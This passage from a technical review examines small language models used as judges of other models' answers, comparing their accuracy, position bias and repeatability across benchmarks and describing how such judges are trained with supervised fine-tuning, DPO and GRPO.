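Qwen3.5-9B scored 66.7% on the newer collection, a figure that is hardly comparable with Llama-3.1-8B's 67.0% in *REIFE*. About two thirds of the newer collection's labels record human preferences, on which no judge can get close to 100%, and the best of the 21 judges reached only 72.7%. Qwen3.5-9B was level with Llama-4-Scout and six points behind a model 300 times its size. Sampling error is under one point either way.

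Each judge gave its overall verdict with the answers in only one order, and unreadable verdicts count as errors. The accuracy figure combines all 17 sources, so it can't show whether newer small judges still choose the polished wrong answer as often as Llama-3.1-8B did.

Besides the overall verdicts, the researchers asked every judge which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humor or factual accuracy, and they asked in both orders. Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B chose the answer in the second position about 80% of the time. A judge that does this in both orders must choose the second position both times on at least 60% of the questions, so it can pick the same answer in both orders on at most 40%. The actual shares were lower, partly because some replies named neither answer. Qwen3.5-0.8B clearly picked the same answer in both orders on only 16.5% of the questions, and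 Qwen3.5-2B on 10.6%. For the other 19 judges, the share ranged from 27% to 64%.

The researchers left these two models out of their main analyses of agreement. Qwen3.5-2B's overall verdicts were still right 59.3% of the time, so a judge that is nearly useless on detailed questions can have some value for overall verdicts.

The attribute questions also help to locate a small judge's errors. When two of the 19 remaining judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attributes on which both gave a stable reply. This suggests that judges often notice the same differences and weigh them differently. (They agreed less on the attributes that matter most for correctness, at 64% for factual accuracy and 66% for whether the final answer was right.) To test this, the researchers left each model unchanged and learned new weights for its attribute replies:

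P(A better) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is +1 if answer A has more of the attribute, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if the judge gave no stable reply. The weights w and the constant b come from labeled examples, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. Accuracy on new pairs rose from 63.8% to 69.5% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 66.7% to 71.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. The 27-billion-parameter model gained less, from 70.8% to 74.3%.

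Small judges therefore seem to detect more about the answers than their verdicts reflect. But the researchers fitted separate weights for each source, so part of the gain comes from learning the preferences specific to that source. For example, longer answers tend to win in one collection and lose in another. The method also takes a lot of computation because it uses 174 questions per pair, although a version with six attributes, or 12 questions, kept most of the gain.

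### Repeatable verdicts that are wrong

Two studies from 2026 show why running a small judge twice is a poor way to check it without labeled data.

Tiwari compared Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with nine human raters on 100 questions, split evenly between factual knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. GPT-2 answered each question three times with different sampling settings. The judges' rubric covered correctness, instruction following, completeness, clarity and any constraints on the writing.

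Llama and Qwen nearly always repeated their scores exactly, but their mean error against the human average was 27.7 points for Llama and 18.6 for Qwen. Both scored answers too high, Qwen by 9.5 points and Llama by more than twice as much. Llama was less accurate even though its scores were more repeatable. Its scores also correlated less with the human average, but the 95% intervals for the correlations, 0.15 to 0.41 for Llama and 0.18 to 0.49 for Qwen, overlap too much to separate the judges on that measure.

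The human scores are unlikely to be the problem, because the correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.97. It may be that high because many of GPT-2's answers were plainly bad, in which case the judges missed errors that people found obvious. The two judges' scores also correlated more with each other (0.53) than with the raters' scores, so agreement between two small judges is weak evidence that they are right.

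| Type of question | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

These correlations with the human average are imprecise because each is based on 60 answers, but both judges did best on factual questions and poorly on reasoning and writing. In mathematics, only Qwen's scores correlated with the human scores. Controlling for answer length hardly changed the overall correlations, so a simple preference for longer answers doesn't explain the errors.

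*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the larger study, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench and collected about 541,000 judgments. One part compared the judges' verdicts with the reference labels. Another repeated each item three to five times with the answers in both orders, at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from the output. The researchers switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could. Qwen 3 8B is the only judge known to have fewer than ten billion parameters.

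Qwen 3 8B nearly always gave the same verdict when given the same prompt again, but its verdict often depended on the order of the answers. It was the most repeatable of the 17 judges that took the repetition test on MT-Bench, where its agreement with itself, measured as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.99. On JudgeBench, its alpha was 0.98. When the two answers swapped places, it changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with averages of 9.9% and 17.3% for all 17 judges.

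Norman and colleagues also report a position-bias score, which they define as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first position. Qwen 3 8B had the worst score of the 21 judges, 0.192. But under that definition, a judge that changes 18.9% of its verdicts and never declares a tie could score at most about 0.095. The scores don't quite match the definition, so the share of changed verdicts is the safer measure.

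On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B matched the reference label in 64.5% of cases. If this accuracy holds across both orders of the answers, the judge was right both times on about 46% of pairs, changed its verdict on 37%, and was wrong both times on about 17%. Swapping the answers would reveal the changed verdicts, but only labeled data can reveal the pairs it got wrong both times.

High repeatability is also unsurprising at temperature 0. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at that setting, but as few as 70% at temperature 1. A near-perfect score on a repeat test may therefore reflect the temperature setting more than the quality of the judge.

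They recommend reporting Cohen's kappa alongside raw agreement and treating kappa as the main result. For Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench, kappa is 0.41 and raw agreement is 81.0%. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but this can explain only part of it. With three equally common labels, correcting 81.0% for chance would give a kappa of about 0.72. The rest of the gap probably arises because raw agreement leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa includes them. On JudgeBench, which has no tied labels, raw agreement of 64.5% corresponds to a kappa of 0.29, which is what the formula gives.

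### Size and generation

Newer small judges are better than older ones, and larger judges are usually better than small ones, so comparing a new small model with an old large one mixes the effects of generation and size. The Llama results in *REIFE* separate the two. Going from eight to 70 billion parameters added 17.5 points to the four-set average for Llama 3 and 15.9 points for Llama 3.1. At seven or eight billion parameters, going from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 added 16.9 points. Meta released those two generations a year apart, so one year of development raised the average about as much as a ninefold increase in size. Llama-3.1-8B beat Llama-2-70B by 67.0% to 62.9%.

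Newer generations of models seem better partly because they were trained on more data. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 2 on 2.2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives a rough measure of the computing used to train a model. This measure is 1.5 × 10²³ for Llama-2-70B and 1.2 × 10²³ for Llama-3-8B, and their average accuracies are also nearly the same, at 62.9% and 62.1%. One such match could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that training a small model on more data can make up for its size.

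The effect of size varies by model family. Yi-1.5's average score rose by only one point between 9 and 34 billion parameters, and its score on the adversarial pairs fell by 2.5 points. In a comparison by Shi and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B scored 80.8% with the base protocol, while Qwen-2.5-72B, which is eight times as large, scored 79.4%.

Among the Qwen3.5 models in *JudgeProfile*, which belong to one generation, size matters most at the small end. Accuracy rises by 11 points from 0.8 to 2 billion parameters, 4.5 points from 2 to 4 billion, 3 points from 4 to 9 billion and 4 points from 9 to 27 billion. The models with 122 and 397 billion parameters score slightly below the 27-billion one. One possible reason is that these two models use only 10 and 17 billion of their parameters for any one token, so they are in a sense smaller than they look. Another is that the researchers used Qwen3.5-27B's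 own verdicts to screen the collection, which may have favored that model.

Larger judges also usually did better at a specialized task, choosing between two replies to hateful messages. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compares a larger and a smaller judge from each of several families, using the same prompts and criteria. The larger judge agreed better with people in 46 of 72 cases when the replies belonged to the same instance, and in 59 of 72 when they came from different instances. Both results are statistically significant, but a larger judge may not do better with a particular prompt and criterion.

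Recent evidence on whether newer generations of models judge better is more limited for small models, because *JudgeProfile* has no two small models of the same size from successive generations of one family. Qwen3.5-4B, from 2026, scores five points higher than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, from 2025, despite having fewer parameters. But DeepSeek built the older model mainly for step-by-step reasoning, so the difference may reflect its purpose as well as its age.

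Norman and colleagues also report that Qwen 3 8B, from April 2025, scored 64.5% on JudgeBench and Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, scored 66.4%, a difference well within sampling error. On RewardBench, which has almost 3,000 pairs, Llama scored 89.2% and Qwen 82.9%. Llama also changed its verdict less often when the answers were swapped on JudgeBench, doing so on 25.3% of pairs, compared with 36.7% for Qwen.

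## Training a judge on example verdicts and preference pairs

Developers make a trained judge by adjusting a model's weights specifically for judging. They usually start from a small model that already follows instructions and show it thousands of examples. Each example pairs a prompt, containing an instruction and one or two answers, with the verdict the judge should produce, often accompanied by a critique that explains the verdict in writing.

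### From raw answers to training examples

The first step is to collect instructions and several answers to each. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) drew 105,000 instructions from four public collections, gathered answers from 11 open models and paired the answers at random. Most later projects start from public datasets that already contain answers and labels.

Next, each example needs a verdict and usually a critique. The simplest method is to ask a larger model, called the teacher, for both. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 score the two answers in each pair and explain the scores, which cost about $4,000 for 100,000 examples.

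If a dataset already labels the correct verdicts, only the critiques need to be generated. *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judge each example 20 times, then kept the critiques that led to the labeled verdict as good examples and the others as bad ones. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) instead had a model argue once for the right verdict and once for a wrong one. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024), the judge being trained writes several critiques itself, which are sorted into right and wrong by whether their verdicts match the labels. *Think-J* (2025) adds a second model to write whichever kind the judge didn't produce.

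All these methods can produce bad critiques with correct verdicts. In a pairwise comparison, a model that guesses at random four times will match the label at least once on 94% of pairs, so a matching verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning. A model that is instead asked to argue for a given verdict will defend it even when the label is wrong.

The third step is filtering. Selene Mini's developers found that 23.7% of the critiques written for a wrong verdict didn't support it, compared with 0.8% for the right one. They removed the mismatched critiques only from the good examples. Some of the bad examples may therefore have taught the judge to avoid contradicting itself, which is easier than spotting a bad answer. The developers also used a reward model to remove low-quality examples from four of their largest datasets.

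The fourth step is to counter known biases. Developers reduce position bias by adding a copy of each training pair with the answers swapped. In a test by Zhu and colleagues with 3,500 training examples, this raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap from 73.5% to 78.9%. Agreement with GPT-4 rose by less than one percentage point.

A judge can also overfit to the prompt format used in training. When Zhu and colleagues trained a judge without reference answers and then gave it reference answers during testing, its agreement with GPT-4 fell from 75.9% to 73.1%, even though reference answers should help. They solved this by including reference answers in a random subset of the training examples. Agreement was then 76.9% without reference answers and 80.4% with them.

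### The SFT and DPO losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Let x be the prompt, and let y = (c, j) be the desired output, which consists of a critique c and a verdict j. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the loss is

L_SFT = −log π(c, j | x) = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to an output, and yₜ is the output's t-th token. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write this exact critique and verdict.

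Every token counts equally in the sum, so if the critique has 200 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict contributes only one of 201 terms. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the critique from some examples so that the model had to produce the verdict directly. They report that this was critical for accuracy even when the finished judge wrote critiques.

The other weakness of SFT is that it trains the model only on correct outputs. A critique that ends in "A is better" and one that ends in "B is better" share most of their wording, so making the first more likely can make the second more likely too. *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator* (Andrei, 2024) reports that at Atla, the company that made Selene Mini, the probabilities of accurate and inaccurate judgments both rose during SFT.

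Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both kinds of output. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train language models on preferences without reinforcement learning. For a judge, the preferred output y⁺ is a critique that ends in the right verdict, and the rejected output y⁻ is one that ends in the wrong verdict:

L_DPO = −log σ(β × [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π_ref(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) + log π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

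π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, σ again gives a probability, and β controls how much a given change counts. "Preferred" refers to the judge's output and not to one of the two answers, which are both part of the prompt x. If answer B is better, the preferred output is the critique that chooses B.

At the start the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the right critique by 5 and lowers that of the wrong one by 15, the bracket becomes 20 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so DPO can make the right output less likely. For example, the loss would also be 0.13 if the log-probability of the right critique fell by 5 and that of the wrong one fell by 25.

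To prevent this, several projects add the SFT loss on the preferred output:

L = L_DPO(y⁺, y⁻) + α × L_SFT(y⁺)

Selene Mini uses this loss with α = 1, and Wang and colleagues use a version that adjusts the SFT part for length. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues train with SFT first and then DPO.

Andrei trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one with SFT, one with DPO, and one with a loss combining the two. The average correlation with reference scores was 0.49 for the combined loss and 0.43 for each of the others. The combined loss also did best on RewardBench, but DPO alone did best on a set of comparisons. The evidence for the combined loss is only moderate because it comes from one company's experiment on four benchmarks, without error bars. Two of the strongest small judges described below were trained with SFT alone, which suggests that the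 choice of data matters at least as much as the choice of loss.

### Four recipes and their results

| Judge | Base model | Training data | Source of verdicts | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeLM-7B (October 2023) | Vicuna-7B | 100,000 pairs | GPT-4 | SFT |
| Prometheus 2 7B (May 2024) | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 100,000 scored answers, 200,000 pairs | GPT-4 | SFT on two models, then merging |
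| OffsetBias 8B (July 2024) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 268,000 existing examples, 8,504 new pairs | Existing labels; new pairs have a deliberately bad answer | SFT |
| Selene Mini 8B (January 2025) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 577,000 examples from 16 datasets | Existing labels | DPO and SFT |

**JudgeLM-7B** scores each answer before writing its reasons, so a user who needs only the verdict can stop it early. Stopped early, it judges 5,000 pairs in 3 minutes on eight graphics cards, compared with 50 minutes when it also writes the reasons. In a test with 3,500 training examples, it agreed with GPT-4 75.5% of the time when the reasons came first and 75.9% when the scores came first.

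On Zhu and colleagues' own test set, JudgeLM-7B agreed with GPT-4 on 81.1% of pairs without reference answers and 84.1% with them, while GPT-3.5 agreed on 73.8% and 71.5%. For a version without the bias countermeasures, agreement rose steadily with more training data, from 75.9% with 3,500 examples to 83.7% with 100,000. This was slightly higher than the full version's agreement without reference answers, so the countermeasures seem to have reduced agreement a little while producing a judge that can work with or without a reference answer.

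**Prometheus 2 7B** can both score single answers and compare two. Kim and colleagues started from 20,000 instructions, each with five answers that represent the scores from 1 to 5. The five answers to each instruction form ten pairs, or 200,000 in total, and the existing scores determine the winner of each pair. For each pair, GPT-4 then wrote a critique comparing the two answers. Annotators checked 200 of these critiques and found that 99.5% fit the verdict.

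Kim and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B on scoring and another on comparison, and then combined their weights. In the simplest version, each weight in the final model is a weighted average:

θ_final = α × θ_scoring + (1 − α) × θ_comparison

According to the paper, the released model was made with DARE-Linear, which discards a random part of each copy's changes to the base model and enlarges the rest before the copies are merged. This method scored only slightly better than plain averaging.

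| Training of Mistral-7B | Scoring: correlation with GPT-4 | Comparison: accuracy on human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% |
| Scoring only | 0.539 | 64.8% |
| Comparison only | – | 72.6% |
| Both tasks in one model | 0.485 | 73.1% |
| Two models merged | 0.624 | 73.5% |

These figures are averages over three test sets per task. Merging clearly helped with scoring, where training one model on both tasks did worse than training it on scoring alone. (The 0.624 average includes a correlation of 0.659 on one test set, for which the paper's main results give 0.617. With the lower figure, the average is 0.610.) On the comparison task, merging made little difference on average, beating joint training by 0.4 points, but it lost by more than 5 points on one test set. Merging two models trained on the same task brought no benefit, so averaging models doesn't by itself explain the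 improvement in scoring.

**OffsetBias 8B** is meant to reduce specific judging errors. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) studied judges' errors and described six biases. For example, judges favored long answers, answers with impressive details such as numbers and citations, and answers that addressed a question quoted in the text instead of the instruction itself.

Park and colleagues then created pairs in which the bad answer looks attractive. For 3,062 of them, they adapted the method behind LLMBar's GPTInst subset, in which GPT-4 writes the bad answer by responding to a similar instruction instead of the original one. For the other 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a false fact or a missing part. They discarded pairs that both GPT-3.5 and an earlier version of their judge got right. These 8,504 pairs made up about 3% of the training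 data.

| Test set | Llama-3-8B | After 268,000 existing examples | With the new pairs added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 44.8% | 63.7% | 76.3% |
| LLMBar-Natural | 75.0% | 81.5% | 86.5% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 72.2% | 73.7% | 77.9% |
| EvalBiasBench | 51.2% | 66.3% | 85.0% |

Part of the jump of more than 30 points on LLMBar-Adversarial comes from similarity between the training and test data. The judge reached 91.8% on GPTInst, the subset whose method Park and colleagues had borrowed. On GPTOut, whose bad answers come from a different method, the new pairs added only one point. Without the 3,062 pairs modeled on GPTInst, accuracy over all of LLMBar fell from 81.4% to 67.2%, while accuracy on MT-Bench hardly changed. The judge seems to have learned something more general from the pairs with deliberate flaws, because leaving them out lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points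 on all three benchmarks in that comparison.

EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 cases from Park and colleagues, also shows how ordinary training data can create a bias. Some of its instructions ask for a summary but don't include the text. The good answer asks for the missing text, and the bad one makes up a summary. Accuracy on such cases was 61.5% before training, 34.6% after training on the existing examples and 92.3% with the new pairs. There are only 13 of these cases, but the differences are large. Park and colleagues suggest that judges learn to prefer GPT-4's style because GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers in common training sets. In their new pairs, GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected answers. They warn that this could create the opposite bias, so they advise against training on the new pairs alone.

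**Selene Mini 8B** was trained on public datasets. Its developers used only those published after 2023, because the answers in older ones tend to come from weaker models, and tested each dataset separately before including it. About 70% of the training examples contain a critique and a verdict, and the rest contain only a verdict. Training took 16 hours on eight graphics cards.

After training, Llama-3.1-8B had an average score of 0.756 over three kinds of task, up from 0.660 before training. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, scored 0.743. The average combines correlations and accuracies, so individual results are easier to interpret. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 89.1% on RewardBench and from 60.8% to 73.2% on InstruSum, but fell from 73.0% to 68.8% on a set of long answers to questions.

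The closest competitor was SFR-Judge-8B, from Wang and colleagues, with an average of 0.749. It started from the same Llama model and used a similar loss with 680,000 preference pairs. Its training included an unusual task, reconstructing the answers from a verdict and critique. The gap of 0.007 between the two judges on these tests is too small to rank them. For most comparison tests, Wang and colleagues ran both answer orders and reported the better result, which makes their accuracies somewhat higher than the average over both orders.

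### Learning from the judge's own correct verdicts

The strongest small judge of this kind in a late-2025 comparison was FARE-8B, from *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 2.5 million examples covering comparison, scoring, finding the faulty step in a solution, and checking an answer with or without a reference. They made some of the new pairs from questions with known answers, sorting up to 20 responses per question from a pool of 12 models into right and wrong. They made other pairs by inserting errors into correct software commands.

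Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The current judge writes four critiques with verdicts for each new example.
2. The researchers compare the verdicts with the label and keep one correct output at random. If all four are wrong, they drop the example.
3. They train the judge on the outputs they kept, using the SFT loss, and start the next round with the updated judge.

| Judge | JudgeBench (strict) | RM-Bench | When2Call (strict) |
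| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FARE-8B | 55.7% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| FARE-8B's starting point | 48.3% | 78.1% | 59.7% |
| CompassJudger-7B | 49.1% | 82.2% | 41.7% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 44.6% | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 52.3% | 79.9% | 64.8% |

RM-Bench tests whether a judge is swayed by differences in style, and When2Call tests judgments about using software tools. RISE-Judge is the model from Yu and colleagues. In the same comparison, Selene Mini scored 21.1% on JudgeBench, below chance.

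The most informative comparison is with the prompted Qwen3-8B, which comes from the same pretrained model as FARE-8B but received general training from its developer, Alibaba, instead of training for judging. FARE-8B leads it by 3.4 points on JudgeBench, which is within sampling error for 350 pairs, and the two are nearly equal on RM-Bench. FARE-8B is far ahead only on tool use, and its training data included many tool-use examples. Training for judging therefore added much less to a good 2025 model than it had added to Llama-3-8B a year earlier, except on tool use, which general training probably covered less well.

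### What a judge inherits from its teacher

Agreement with a teacher is not accuracy. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, the teacher is right on a share t of pairs, and the student agrees with the teacher on a share a. The student's accuracy s then lies in the range

t − (1 − a) ≤ s ≤ t + (1 − a)

If the teacher is right 80% of the time and the student agrees with it on 90% of pairs, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It reaches 90% only if every disagreement corrects a mistake by the teacher. If the student disagrees at the same rate on pairs the teacher gets right and pairs it gets wrong, the student's accuracy is 74%.

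JudgeLM-7B agreed with GPT-4 on 81.1% of pairs in its own test set, but with human labels on only 65.1% of the 999 pairs in PandaLM's test set. GPT-4, its teacher, agreed with those human labels on 66.5%, so the two models were about equally accurate, though neither was very accurate. Part of the drop comes from the change of test set, as people also disagree with one another. Zhu and colleagues write that JudgeLM's agreement with GPT-4, which exceeds 90% for the largest version, surpasses agreement between humans. But the human figure of 82% comes from MT-Bench, which has different pairs and labels, so the comparison is weak evidence that JudgeLM judges better than people do.

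Prometheus 2 7B scored 93.3% on a test set built the same way as its training data, with labels derived from GPT-4, while the November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 85.5%. On MT-Bench's human votes, Prometheus scored 70.8% and GPT-4 scored 79.9%. Prometheus had learned the conventions of its dataset better than GPT-4 could follow them from a prompt, but this didn't make it better at predicting what people prefer.

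A student model can end up more accurate than its teacher if the teacher's errors are random, because they partly cancel out over thousands of examples. The 33-billion-parameter JudgeLM reached 75.2% accuracy on PandaLM's human labels, almost nine points above the GPT-4 result, though that result came from an earlier paper and may reflect a different prompt. Consistent errors are more dangerous because the student learns them as a rule. For example, a student will learn to prefer longer answers if its teacher usually does.

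The teacher's verdicts can also depend on whether it is given a reference answer. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4 one, its scores and judgments changed for most examples. Labels written without a reference must therefore include many verdicts that GPT-4 would have changed if it had been given one. *FairJudge* (2026) still takes its preferred outputs from a stronger judge and its rejected ones from the current judge or a weaker one. This works only if the stronger judge is usually right when the two differ.

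Xu and colleagues describe a further problem, which they call distribution shift. A small judge trained on a larger model's critiques learns from text that it would not have written itself. The larger model might correctly check a calculation in its critique, and the small judge may learn to claim that it has checked the calculation without being able to do so. In use, the small judge also has to continue from its own mistakes, which the larger model's critiques never contained. Training the judge on its own correct outputs avoids this problem.

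But the method still relies partly on a teacher. FARE-8B's first training examples came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and some of the labels used to judge which outputs were correct also came from large models. Where those labels are wrong, the method discards the judge's correct verdicts and trains it on the incorrect ones.

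## Training a judge by rewarding correct verdicts

FARE-8B learns only from its correct attempts, while reinforcement learning also uses the incorrect ones. For each training pair, the judge writes its reasoning and a verdict several times, and a program assigns each attempt a reward by comparing its verdict with the label. Training then makes higher-reward attempts more likely and the others less likely. DPO also uses incorrect attempts, but usually from a set collected in advance, whereas reinforcement learning keeps collecting new attempts from the current version of the judge.

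### From rewards to new weights

Most small judges of this kind use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train models on math problems. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same pair. If a group of G attempts earns the rewards r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

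where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a judge makes four attempts at a pair in which answer B is better, and two of them choose B. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The two correct attempts get an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the two wrong ones get −1.

If only one of the four attempts had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero. A judge therefore learns nothing about correctness from pairs that are far too easy or far too hard for it.

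The weights then change so as to increase the average of this quantity over all tokens:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps that ratio between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, making a token from a good attempt more than 20% more likely brings no further benefit in that round. Many projects also penalize the judge for drifting too far from its starting point.

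Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so when the verdict is right, training also reinforces any false claims in the reasoning.

### Three judges and where their labels come from

| Judge | Starting model | Training pairs | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeLRM-3B and 7B (April 2025) | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 100,000, scored by GPT-4 | Format, right winner, closeness to GPT-4's scores |
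| J1-8B (May 2025) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22,000, constructed | 1 for the right verdict, otherwise 0 |
| RM-R1-7B (May 2025) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64,000, after 8,700 example critiques | 1 for the right verdict, otherwise −1 |

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that scores each answer from 1 to 10. The judge earns 1 point for the correct format, 2 for putting the right answer ahead (it loses 1.5 if it doesn't), up to 1 for coming close to GPT-4's scores, and 0.2 if its scores are at least as far apart as GPT-4's. If GPT-4 gave two answers 8 and 5, a judge that gives them 8 and 4 earns 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8, and one that gives them 5 and 8 earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

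*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels its training pairs without human votes or a teacher's verdicts. For 17,000 real user requests, the worse answer was made by having a model distort the request and answer the distorted version, much as in LLMBar's GPTInst subset. For the other 5,000 prompts, which are math problems, the worse answer is a solution with the wrong final result.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used public preference data, including the OffsetBias pairs, as well as working code paired with a version containing a deliberate bug. They found that in about 30% of a popular dataset, the rejected answers always contained a formatting marker that the accepted ones lacked. They removed that part because a judge could have earned full rewards on it just by looking for the marker.

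### Rewarding the same verdict in both orders

A judge that favors whichever answer comes first still gets a reward when that answer is the better one. For one version of J1, Whitehouse and colleagues therefore put both orders of each pair in the same training batch and gave a reward only if the judge was right in both.

| Training of J1-8B | PPE Correctness, average | PPE Correctness, strict | JudgeBench, average | JudgeBench, strict |
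| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One order per pair, chosen at random | 58.0% | 38.3% | 53.9% | 36.6% |
| Both orders, rewarded separately | 58.8% | 39.1% | 57.3% | 42.0% |
| Both orders, rewarded only together | 58.3% | 43.9% | 58.5% | 45.4% |

PPE Correctness has 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The joint reward raised strict accuracy on these pairs by almost 5 points but left average accuracy about the same. The judge became more consistent but no better at finding the right answer, and it still changed its verdict on 29% of the pairs when the order of the answers changed.

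Pointwise scoring avoids the problem. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs, rewarding it when it gave the better answer the higher score. It reached 57.7% on JudgeBench, against 45.4% for the best pairwise version under strict scoring, and they conclude that it is the better judge. But this comparison favors the pointwise judge, because random scores without ties would get 50%, while random pairwise verdicts would get 25% on the strict measure. With half a point for each tie, the pointwise judge gets 61.7% on JudgeBench and 58.5% on PPE Correctness, much closer to the pairwise averages of 58.5% and 58.3%. Counted the same way, Llama-3.1-8B already gets about 60% on JudgeBench as a pointwise judge before this training, which mostly reduced its ties there, from 27% to 8%.

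Other judges trained by reinforcement learning can still be very sensitive to the order of the answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that RM-R1-7B scored 81.8% on one test of instruction following with the answers in one order and 69.9% with them in another. On a different test, RRM-7B, a similar judge, scored 75.8% and 29.6% depending on the order, an average of 52.7%, which is hardly better than guessing.

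### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

JudgeLRM allows the most direct comparison, because Chen, Hu and colleagues also trained SFT judges on the same Qwen models and the same data. The table shows agreement with GPT-4 on the JudgeLM test set and with people on PandaLM's:

| Training | 3B, GPT-4 labels | 3B, human labels | 7B, GPT-4 labels | 7B, human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
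| None | 72.3% | 68.5% | 76.9% | 64.0% |
| SFT | 83.6% | 70.6% | 82.0% | 73.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 77.7% | 83.7% | 78.3% |

On GPT-4's labels, reinforcement learning did little better than SFT. On human labels, it beat SFT by 7 points at 3 billion parameters and by 5 points at 7 billion, although both methods used GPT-4's scores for training.

It is unclear whether the training method explains this, because the two judges also write their scores and reasons in a different order. The SFT judge gives its scores first, as in JudgeLM's training data, while JudgeLRM gives its reasons first. The detailed reward also matters. When the 7B judge was rewarded only for the format and the right winner, its agreement with people was 75.8%, just 2.2 points above the SFT judge, a difference within sampling error.

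The gains over SFT were largest on tasks that call for more reasoning:

| Category in PandaLM | Pairs judged to need reasoning | SFT, F1 | JudgeLRM-7B, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entertainment and media | 29% | 62.5 | 67.0 |
| Everyday services | 24% | 60.8 | 65.0 |
| Search | 19% | 58.1 | 60.4 |
| Social networking | 12% | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Office software | 7% | 74.9 | 74.9 |

F1 combines the share of the judge's verdicts of each kind that are right with the share of cases of that kind that it finds. The pattern is neat, but it rests on only five categories and on rough ratings of which pairs need reasoning. In one published example, checking two proposed solutions to x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0 is rated as needing little reasoning, and the rating includes the false claim that x = 2 is correct. Substituting x = 2 gives −20, and the only real solution is 4.

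The RM-R1 paper compares its model with SFT only at 32 billion parameters. Averaged over three benchmarks, RM-R1 scored 81.2%, while a judge trained with SFT to give only verdicts scored 77.4%. A version of RM-R1 trained only on the 8,700 example critiques from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 scored 79.2%. About half of the improvement therefore came before reinforcement learning.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found an even smaller role for rewarding correct verdicts. They trained Qwen3 models, most of them small, to reproduce the 0–9 scores given by gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Some judges learned only the scores, through SFT. Others first learned from the large model's reasoning and then went through GRPO, with a reward that fell with the square of the error. After training, both kinds agreed much more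 with the large model, and the gap between them was small. The GRPO stage mainly reduced broken outputs, such as endless repetition, from 5–10% of cases to under 1%. Judges trained with GRPO alone did worse, so learning from the large model's reasoning was essential.

### Reasoning, data or base model

J1 has no SFT counterpart, but it can be compared with EvalPlanner, a judge trained on the same 22,000 pairs through two rounds of DPO. Both generate reasoning before the verdict.

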